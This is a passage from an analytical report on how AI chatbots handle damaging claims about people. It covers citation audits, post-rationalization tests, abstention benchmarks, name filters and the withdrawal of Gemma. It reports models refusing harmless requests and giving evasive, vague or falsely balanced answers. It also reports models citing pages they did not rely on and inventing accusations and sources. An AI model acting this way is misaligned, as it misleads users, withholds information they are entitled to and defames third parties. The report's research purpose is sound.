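Agnoli and colleagues also found that Overviews omitted sources more often when a bad answer could do more harm. About 6 percent of answers to low-risk questions cited nothing, compared with almost 18 percent for high-risk questions. The provenance requirement would reverse this pattern for accusations, because a system without a source would have to abstain.

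Neither study measured support for damaging claims separately. More than half of the searches in the first study were about sport. The support rate for accusations could be higher, because Google shows fewer Overviews on politically sensitive topics and may take more care with them, or lower, because fewer pages exist about private people.

### Audits of deep research systems

A deep research system searches the web many times and writes a long report with citations. A landlord or employer could use one to investigate an applicant, and the report would look like a professional background check.

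Published scores for these systems vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that between 40 and 80 percent of their citations were accurate. In Perplexity's deep research mode, 97.5 percent of statements lacked support from the system's own sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's system to 94 percent for Claude with web search. It also describes DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. These percentages aren't comparable, partly because some count citations and others count statements, and a report can have a few accurate citations but many unsupported statements.

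A working link to a page on the right subject is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that deep research systems could do well at citing working links to relevant pages while getting the facts wrong, and warned that in law, medicine and finance this creates false trust.

Some errors arise when the system assembles its report. Many systems divide the work among several copies of a model, called agents, one of which coordinates the others. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes to individual agents. In a system built on a smaller model, agents invented facts at every stage. In two systems built on stronger models, the main problem was that the coordinating agent cited the wrong sources. For example, an agent might correctly note that a court fined a company, and the coordinator might then cite a page about a different company. To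 prevent this, the system should keep each accusation with its source passage from the first search to the final report, instead of rematching them at the end.

### How far can automatic judges be trusted?

Most recent audits rely on software to decide whether a page supports a claim, so their results depend on its accuracy. Ding and colleagues tested eight automatic checkers on four sets of AI answers that people had already labelled, 1,610 items in all. They scored each checker by the probability that it would rate a supported sentence above an unsupported one, so a checker that guesses scores 0.5.

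No checker was consistently close to the best on all four sets. One entailment model scored 0.90 on short answers but only 0.53 on one set of long answers. BERTScore did best on that long set, scoring 0.91, even though it measures how similar two texts are and doesn't test whether one follows from the other. Answer length doesn't fully explain these results, because the same entailment model came first on another set of long answers.

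Choosing the checker with the best average on three of the sets also worked badly. On the fourth set, that checker scored on average 0.17 below the best one available. MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against documents, was the steadiest of the eight, but it was still sometimes clearly worse than another checker.

Claude Opus 4.8, a general language model used as a judge, avoided the worst failures, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four sets. But it cost about 100 times as much as the other checkers and gave no usable score for 15 percent of the items. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 items. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people.

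A checker validated on encyclopedia questions may not work on accusations, so a provider needs to test it on accusations labelled by people, including cases such as namesakes, dropped charges and overturned convictions.

### Does the model use the page it cites?

Jonas Wallat and colleagues devised a test for citations that a model attaches after the fact, a habit they call post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in three steps:

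1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy a few words from one of the model's sentences and paste them at the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence.
3. They ask the question again and check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. The first passage was still there, so a model that cites what it relied on should have kept citing it.

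Wallat's team counted how often a model cited the altered passage, but some of those citations might have occurred anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control without the planted words and subtracted the control rate. In the main version of the test, that rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original prompt and the model gives its original answer.

In another version, the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent in the control, which had no planted words. The high citation rate by itself therefore isn't evidence of post-rationalization.

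With the control in place, a small 2024 model's citations moved to the altered passage in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 2.9 percent on a fourth set based on other web pages. The researchers then tested three search agents trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the fourth set. The experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but probably not one of seven or more.

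Rewarding correct answers didn't improve the citations, probably because an agent earned the same reward whichever passage it cited. The researchers gave every agent the same five passages, so agents might behave differently when they search for passages themselves.

The test doesn't directly measure how often a model relies on its sources. A model could answer entirely from memory, keep citing the Heath Ledger passage, and pass. A model could also fail for a defensible reason, because the altered passage does contain planted words from the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this second problem but didn't check by hand how often it occurred. Their results do show that a few matching words can be enough to make a model cite a passage. This could matter for accusations. If the search results include both a court judgment and an anonymous forum post, the model may cite the post because it shares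 words with the answer, and the reader would then see weaker evidence than the system had.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B, another small model from 2024. They asked each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how this changed its tendency to begin a citation.

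One test question was "What is the capital of Uganda?", and the model was given a document stating that the capital is Kampala. An early part of the network detected that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, and later parts used this signal to determine whether to cite. If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it, its internal state at the word "Kampala" should have strongly influenced the citation, but it was not among the strongest influences. The decision to cite seemed to depend heavily on whether names in the question matched names in the document.

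That finding comes from one model given one document at a time, and the researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers. If larger models work similarly, that would help explain why citations point to pages about the wrong person. A newspaper report about a different Jane Doe's conviction matches a question about Jane Doe the accountant as well as the accountant's own staff page does.

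Google's Overviews may also involve post-rationalization, with Gemini, the model behind them, answering largely from memory and finding citations later. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health answers against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between accuracy and how well the citations supported the statements. Overviews with no citations were about as accurate and complete as those with citations. The researchers say their data can't distinguish post-rationalization from other explanations, such as cited pages that were out of date.

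### When a real source does not justify the claim

Lawyers have long dealt with citations that are genuine but don't prove the point. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot says yes and cites a federal rule that sets a 30-day limit. The answer is wrong, even though the citation is real and relevant, because the next part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

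A source has what one paper calls "legal warrant" for a claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies to the facts and the jurisdiction, is up to date, and has the legal status that the answer gives it. In a small pilot with 18 answers that the researchers wrote themselves, sources often supported claims only partially. For example, a rule might support "Ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days" but not "Your appeal is due in 30 days."

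An accusation can cite a real source that doesn't support it. Suppose two judges clear a company director of misleading investors, while a third writes in a dissent that he deceived them. A chatbot could write "A judge found that the director deceived investors" and cite a real judgment about the right man that contains nearly those words. The claim would still be misleading, because the court cleared him and a dissent has no legal force. Checking whether a source supports a claim therefore requires identifying who is speaking in the document and with what authority.

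Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested whether language models can catch such errors. They built 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court, then gave seven models the full text of each decision and asked whether it supported the claim, contradicted it, or didn't mention it. The best model, a Gemini model, was right 97 percent of the time, but it had also helped to create the claims, which may partly explain its lead.

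The models were much better at detecting claims that contradicted the decision than claims that the decision didn't mention. On average they wrongly accepted 4.3 percent of the contradicted claims and 15.4 percent of the unmentioned ones, and the weakest model accepted almost half of the unmentioned ones. The hardest contradicted claims were those that confused the majority with a dissent, and the models classified 86 percent of these correctly. The hardest unmentioned claims were invented references to other cases, and the models classified 72 percent of these correctly. The models also fairly often accepted claims with an added plausible detail, such as the length of a prison sentence.

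Some errors happened because the models used knowledge from outside the cited source. One decision upheld a conviction under a numbered section of New York's traffic law without describing the offence. Models accepted it as support for the claim that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt, apparently because they had learned what the section covers. That inference was harmless, but a checker that does the same with claims about people could approve an accusation against a well-known executive because it learned the rumour in training, even though the cited page doesn't mention it.

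The most serious accusations are probably harder to check than the test results indicate, because Demir and Canbaz left out decisions that triggered a model's safety filters, such as those with detailed descriptions of killings or sexual violence.

### Which property does a provenance requirement need?

Under a provenance requirement, every damaging sentence must have a citation that supports it. This protects the accountant because no document about her reports a theft, so a system that follows the requirement can't accuse her of one. If such a document did exist, it would be equally good evidence whether the model retrieved it before or after writing the sentence. Journalists often begin with a hunch and then look for records, and a well-documented story is no worse because the reporter suspected the answer in advance.

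The accused, the user and a judge can check support by comparing the cited page with the sentence, but they cannot inspect what happened inside the model. A rule requiring proof of faithfulness for each sentence would be impossible to enforce at present. It would also forbid some harmless answers, such as the one about Madoff.

The best argument for requiring faithfulness as well is that checkers make mistakes, so more unsupported claims reach users when a model writes from memory and produces more of them. Suppose a system drafts 1,000 accusations and a checker performs at the average rates from the New York test, approving 97.8 percent of supported claims and 15.4 percent of those that the source doesn't mention. If the model mostly guesses and then looks for a page, perhaps half of its drafts lack support. The checker then approves 489 supported accusations and 77 unsupported ones, so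 almost 14 percent of what users see is unsupported. If the model writes from its documents and only 5 percent of its drafts lack support, the checker approves 929 supported accusations and about 8 unsupported ones, so less than 1 percent of what users see is unsupported. The 50 and 5 percent figures are invented for illustration.

Faithfulness also affects what happens when sources are missing or change. A model that answers from memory and then adds citations may do very well in tests about famous people, because a supporting page nearly always exists. This becomes dangerous when someone asks about a private person and the search finds nothing useful. Similarly, if a newspaper updates an old article to say that a court has acquitted the man it describes, a model that relies on the article will change its answer, but one that relies on memory may still call him guilty and cite the corrected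 article as proof.

A provider can test before release whether a model's answer depends on the source it cites, without looking inside the model. It can ask about a conviction with the court report supplied, then remove the report and ask again. If the model still states the conviction, it doesn't need the report. The provider can also change the verdict in the report to "not guilty" and see whether the answer changes. Both tests should include little-known and invented people, since a model may follow the documents only when it learned nothing about the person in training.

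It therefore makes sense to require support in every answer and to test faithfulness across the whole system. Faithfulness can't replace support, because a model can be faithful to a bad source, for example by relying entirely on an anonymous forum post.

### Do readers open the links?

Most readers don't open the sources that an AI cites. A Pew Research Center study cited by Agnoli and colleagues tracked the browsing of US adults in March 2025. On pages with a Google AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary on only about 1 percent of visits. A randomised experiment cited by Xu and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews also cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38 percent. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Chatbot users may be more curious, or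 they may overstate how often they click.

Someone who asks when a football match starts has little reason to open a source, so these averages may understate how often people check an accusation. No study in this area appears to have measured how often they do. An employer who reads that an applicant went to prison has a reason to open the source, but may simply interview someone else.

In an experiment by Yifan Ding and others, published in 2025, people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations, even if the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. An unsupported accusation may therefore do more damage with a link than without one.

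This is a practical reason for the provider to check that its sources support an answer before displaying it, in addition to the Munich court's view that links don't excuse a false summary. The provider can also help users check by showing the supporting passage next to the accusation, with its date and the detail that identifies the person. A user who sees "Jane Doe, 34, of Bristol" beside a claim about a Leeds accountant may notice the mistake without opening the source.

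## Does requiring evidence make models evasive?

A system that needs evidence for its accusations will withhold some true ones, because no check is perfect. It is evasive when it withholds or blurs a claim that the available evidence would have justified. But if it has no good evidence that a builder cheated a customer, it is right to abstain, even if he did cheat.

Suppose a woman is choosing a care home for her father and asks a chatbot whether a particular home is safe. The system finds a recent report by official inspectors that staff left six residents without their medicine for days. A good answer would give the finding and its date. An evasive one could take several forms.

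| Form of evasiveness | What the system might write |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't comment on individual care homes." |
| Vagueness | "There have been some concerns about this home." |
| False balance | "Inspectors have criticised the home, but many families are happy with it." |
| Changing the subject | A list of questions to ask when visiting any care home |

If the model refuses, the woman at least knows to look elsewhere. False balance is harder to notice because both halves of the sentence may be true. But the families' happiness is not evidence of whether residents got their medicine. The vague answer would be wrong even if the inspectors had found nothing, because it would then be an unsourced accusation.

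Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether a system is being evasive. "I found no reliable evidence of mistreatment" is honest if the search found nothing, but false if the system has just read an inspectors' report documenting it. Anyone testing for evasiveness therefore has to know which documents the system had.

### How many true accusations does a check cost?

Suppose a model without any check would make 1,000 accusations, 600 true and 400 false. A provider adds a check that passes 90 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. Users now see 540 true accusations and 20 false ones, so the false share of what they see falls from 40 percent to 3.6 percent. The check also blocks 60 true accusations.

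In some of those 60 cases, there may be no document that supports the claim, so the system was right to abstain. In others, the check will have wrongly rejected a source that does support it. A better check would recover only the claims withheld by mistake.

The provider can also make the check looser or stricter. The pass rates in the table are invented. As in the earlier threshold formula, a false accusation does 20 units of harm, and a true one does 1 unit of good as gossip or 5 as a warning.

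| Setting | True accusations withheld | False accusations shown | Total cost if gossip | Total cost if warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 400 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Loose: passes 97% of true, 15% of false | 18 | 60 | 1,218 | 1,290 |
| Medium: passes 90% of true, 5% of false | 60 | 20 | 460 | 700 |
| Strict: passes 70% of true, 1% of false | 180 | 4 | 260 | 980 |
| Block everything | 600 | 0 | 600 | 3,000 |

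Going from the loose setting to the medium one blocks 42 more true accusations and 40 more false ones. Going from medium to strict blocks another 120 true accusations but only 16 more false ones. This second change is still worthwhile for gossip but not for warnings. For gossip, even blocking everything is better than the loose check, which may be why a provider without a good check is tempted to refuse whole subjects.

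A more accurate check reduces both errors. If it passed 95 percent of the true accusations and 2 percent of the false ones, it would withhold 30 true ones and show 8 false ones, fewer of each than the medium setting.

The number of true accusations a check withholds also depends on how often the model is wrong without it. If 960 of the 1,000 accusations were true, the medium setting would withhold 96 true ones to stop 38 false ones. As models become more accurate, a check that once did little damage can start to make them look evasive, so the provider should measure the check's effects again for each new model.

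### Models tend to guess

Language models tend to guess rather than evade unless they have a strong reason to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking a leading open model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and his colleagues add that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive.

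How often models guess varies enormously. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures it with a test of specialist knowledge in areas such as law, health and business. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the model has no search tools. Its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

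wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. In October 2026 it was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's next models had higher rates, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

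The guessing rate doesn't measure how often a model has to guess. The published scores allow a rough estimate of what each model would do with 1,000 questions. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test. The last two columns both add a point for each right answer, but one subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer and the other subtracts 20.

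| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 670 | −1,610 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 534 | −340 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 653 | 173 | 174 | 480 | −2,807 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 459 | 60 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is the best of the four if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, even though it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. If a mistake does 20 times as much harm, as in the gossip example, Gemini 4 Argon is the best, and the only one that does more good than harm. It achieves this by not fully answering about half the questions. Many users would find that exasperating in a homework chatbot, but it is much closer to what they should want from one that answers questions about their neighbours.

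The comparison is a little unfair because nobody told the models that a mistake would lose 20 points, and telling them might have made them abstain more. A provider can also change how much a given model guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 percent at high reasoning effort and 4 percent at medium effort.

Hedging is a poor substitute for abstaining. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), about 75 percent of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64 percent versus 40 percent), but the wording was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If accusations follow the same pattern, a model told to add "reportedly" when it is unsure will still state many false accusations without a hedge, and it will hedge some true ones.

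The same experiment included questions that lacked necessary context, such as which person or thing they were about. Models sometimes asked for clarification. When they answered anyway, in only 27 of 471 answers did they mention the missing context or say what they had assumed. Someone who asks about Jane Doe would want to know which Jane Doe the answer describes.

### Can a model learn when to abstain?

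Training can teach a model to abstain more without making it useless. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a small model to recognise questions it couldn't answer and to explain what was missing. As training progressed, the model abstained on more of the unanswerable questions, gave better explanations, and answered more of the answerable questions correctly. *TIAR* (2026) rewards abstention differently, and reports that its method brings a small model closer to much larger ones such as GPT-5.2.

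In results like these, a trained model may make fewer mistakes for reasons unrelated to abstaining. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) proposes comparing methods at the same coverage, which is the share of questions answered. A method can then do better by withholding more of the answers that would have been wrong or by turning wrong answers into right ones, and only the first shows that the model can tell when to abstain.

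For a check that only withholds claims and never rewrites them, the calculation is simple. Let r be the share of claims that were false before the check, c the share that the check lets through, and g the share of withheld claims that were false. The share of false claims among those that users see is then

(r − (1 − c) × g) / c

In the example with 1,000 accusations, r is 0.40 and c is 0.56. The medium check withheld 440 accusations, of which 380 were false, so g is about 0.86. The formula gives 0.036, matching the earlier 3.6 percent. A high g distinguishes a careful system from a timid one. If the check had withheld 440 accusations at random, g would have been 0.40, and 40 percent of the accusations users saw would still have been false.

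A model can also learn one fixed level of caution and apply it to everything. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) includes a control that could detect this. It compares two versions of a model trained on the same instructions, which state different confidence thresholds. For one version, the penalty for a wrong answer changes with the threshold. For the other, it stays fixed. If both versions behave the same way after training, matching the penalty to the threshold had no effect. A provider that wants a stricter threshold for accusations than for other claims needs to know whether its training produces that difference.

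Retrieval can make a model abstain less, even when the documents don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that several models answered more questions correctly when given retrieved passages, but often gave false answers instead of abstaining when the passages were insufficient. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6 percent with them. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. Some of any such drop is appropriate, since some passages do contain the answer, and both models are old now. But if someone asks whether a plumber has a criminal record, the search may well return pages about the plumber's prices and opening hours, and a model that answers because it has those pages will be guessing.

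Telling a model to abstain may not help if the document is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the right answer in passages with a plausible false one and tested whether small models would notice and abstain. Instructions alone didn't solve the problem. Some methods in the study also had the model answer again without documents, for comparison. Like a safety filter, that comparison would help mainly with famous people.

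Researchers have studied the opposite error too, mainly in models that refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. XSTest, a benchmark that Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains 250 safe questions of this kind, such as how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright and partly refused another 22 percent. Justin Cui and colleagues, who built the much larger OR-Bench in 2024, found that models that rejected more harmful requests generally rejected more harmless ones as well.

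A model that reacts to words in this way might refuse to discuss a conviction whenever a question contains a name and the word "rapist", even when it has been given the judgment. A provenance requirement could reduce that kind of refusal because it defines when the model may answer. This is speculation, though, and the general results above may not carry over to accusations in either direction. Specialist facts and unanswerable puzzles involve no third party, whereas developers have trained their models to be cautious about real people, so a model could guess freely about contract law and still refuse every question about a dentist.

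### Blocked names and a withdrawn model

Evidence about named people is more relevant, though some of it concerns remedies much cruder than a check on evidence. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, whose report the AI Incident Database reproduces, found that a filter outside the model was stopping the output at certain names, whatever the context. TechSpot lists the other names as Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the filter affected only the ChatGPT apps, not developers using OpenAI's models through its API.

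ChatGPT had falsely accused both Hood and Turley. It is less certain why the others were on the list. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called the explanations speculation. Edwards replied that the filter dated from April 2023 and came from a settlement with Hood, though Hood said he dropped the matter. The name "David Mayer" soon worked again, and OpenAI told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

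A name filter prevents false accusations against the people on its list, but it also withholds everything else about them, including the fact that Hood exposed the bribery ChatGPT had accused him of. It does the same for anyone else who shares a listed name. And it protects only people who have found out about a false accusation and complained loudly enough. This is the "block everything" setting from the earlier table, applied to a handful of people. It can be defensible for a few days while engineers work on something better, but in Hood's case it lasted well over a year.

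Google took a broader step in 2025, when it pulled Gemma, a family of models it releases for developers to build on, from AI Studio after a complaint from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Someone had asked Gemma, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" According to her letter, quoted in TechCrunch's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, Gemma's answer was that during a 1987 campaign for the state senate a state trooper had accused her of pressuring him to obtain prescription drugs for her, in a relationship that involved "non-consensual acts". There was no such accusation, and the campaign was in 1998. The answer also included links to news articles that didn't exist.

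Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try out its models. Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, a use Google never intended. Developers could still use it through the programming interface. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office, reports her objection that Google was treating such output as an unavoidable fault of all language models, and that the removal did not address the risk.

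A model that answers from memory cannot cite a document to support an accusation, so a provider has good reason not to offer it to the public as a source of facts about people. But removing the model from one website meant that ordinary users lost every other answer it could have given them, and it remained just as likely to invent crimes in products that developers built on it. An evidence check would have been a narrower remedy. With one, the model could easily have given a useful answer to the question about Blackburn by saying that a search had found no report of any such accusation.

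Studies of chatbots' answers about politicians show that refusals can depend on something other than evidence. In *The Silence of the LLMs*, Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh asked several chatbots about Russian, Ukrainian and American politicians in three languages. Google's Bard (now Gemini) consistently refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google Search could find the information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Sander Noels and colleagues asked 14 models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted outright refusals separately from answers that left out or played down accusations, and found both, mostly in ways that suited the audience in the provider's home country.

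If a chatbot answers a question in English but refuses it in Russian, and it could have used the same documents for both, a lack of evidence can't be the reason. Comparing languages is therefore an easy way to test for evasiveness, though a system that is equally evasive in every language would pass.

### The chilling effect in press law

Newspapers faced this problem long before chatbots did. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that the press is protected well enough if newspapers can defend themselves by proving their claims true. Justice Brennan wrote that critics of officials might stay silent even about true things, because of "doubt whether it can be proved in court or fear of the expense". Lawyers call this the chilling effect, and it comes from uncertainty as much as from the rule itself. An editor who can't predict what a jury will accept avoids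 borderline stories, so some true stories that would have been safe to publish never appear.

The effect is difficult to measure because nobody can count the articles that journalists decided not to write. In *Defamation Law's Chilling Effect* (2004), Chris Dent and Andrew Kenyon tried to measure it indirectly by comparing the contents of Australian newspapers, which generally had to prove their accusations true, with those of American newspapers, which *Sullivan* protected. The American papers printed defamatory allegations more often, especially about politicians and companies.

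That fits the theory, but the comparison has limits. The two countries differ in much besides defamation law, including their politics, the size of their newspaper markets and how aggressive reporters are expected to be. Dent and Kenyon also counted allegations without establishing which were true, so we can't tell whether Australian readers missed valuable information, like the 60 true accusations in the example, or the law protected people from false accusations, like the other 380. The study also predates reforms to Australia's defamation law.

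The comparison with the press suggests that a provider may have stronger reasons to be evasive than a newspaper has. A newspaper builds its reputation by publishing true accusations. A company that sells a general chatbot gains almost nothing when it correctly tells one user that a roofer has been fined, but it can end up in court if it is wrong. If the provider counts only the harm for which someone can sue it, it ignores the harm of withholding true accusations, and blocking everything becomes the least harmful setting in the table. Users rarely push back either, because, like the woman who hears nothing about the care home, they don't know that anything was withheld.

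Wherever companies can be liable for false statements, they have an incentive to make their models evasive, with or without a provenance requirement. The requirement might weaken that incentive. Engineers could use a written standard to decide when an accusation is well enough supported to make, and a provider that followed the standard could use this in an American court as evidence of reasonable care, though it would help less in England.

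### Saying more without accusing anyone

When a system lacks the evidence to make an accusation itself, the best alternative is often to report what others have said and attribute it to them. If it can't establish that a landlord kept his tenants' deposits but has a newspaper article in which three named tenants say he did, it can report what they said and what he answered. Attribution becomes evasive when the evidence supports a stronger statement. Once a court has ordered the landlord to repay the deposits, a user who reads only that "tenants have alleged that he kept them" would reasonably think the matter was still open.

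If the system finds nothing, it can list the sources it searched. How much a failed search tells the user depends on how complete the records are. If a country's medical regulator publishes a full list of the doctors it has struck off, a doctor's absence from it is strong evidence that she hasn't been struck off. Finding no newspaper article about a babysitter's thefts means very little, because newspapers don't report most thefts. A good answer would make this difference clear. The software should also compile the list of searches from its own log, because a language model asked to describe its search could invent the description too.

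The system can tell users about records it can't open itself. For example, it could tell a parent hiring a tutor which official body carries out criminal record checks and who may request one. These bodies usually ask for a date of birth and proof of identity, so they are less likely than a chatbot to confuse two people with the same name. But this advice can also be evasive. If the system already has the regulator's decision about the tutor, it should report the decision rather than send the parent to find it.

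These remedies won't last if developers judge their systems only by how many false accusations the systems make. The test by Jackson and colleagues gives no points for abstaining, yet when they first ran it, a model that never answered would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 37. (The leading models now score far above zero.) Scoring of this kind would not reflect Anthropic's view that an unhelpful answer isn't automatically safe.

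The obvious correction is to count a withheld true claim as an error. This changes the threshold for answering. Keep p, B and H (probability, benefit and harm) from the earlier formula, and let M be the penalty for withholding a true claim. A model does better by answering when

p × B − (1 − p) × H > −p × M

which simplifies to

p > H / (H + B + M)

For gossip, a penalty of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.95 to about 0.91, and a penalty of 4 lowers it to 0.80. A large penalty would therefore bring back the guessing that the evidence requirement was meant to stop.

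A test can avoid this by applying the penalty only if the model had sufficient evidence. The paired test suggested earlier for Apertus, with and without a court judgment, would work if the testers supplied the documents. They could add a third case, with a judgment against someone else of the same name. A system that always refuses would fail when given the right judgment, and one that always accuses would fail the other two cases. Graders should also fail vague answers, such as a mention of "some concerns", when the right judgment is supplied, or models will learn to give them.

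After release, the provider can have people review a random sample of the accusations its check withheld, just as it reviews complaints about the ones users saw. If the reviewers find that 14 percent of the withheld claims were true, as in the example, they can use the documents to judge how many of those the system should have made.
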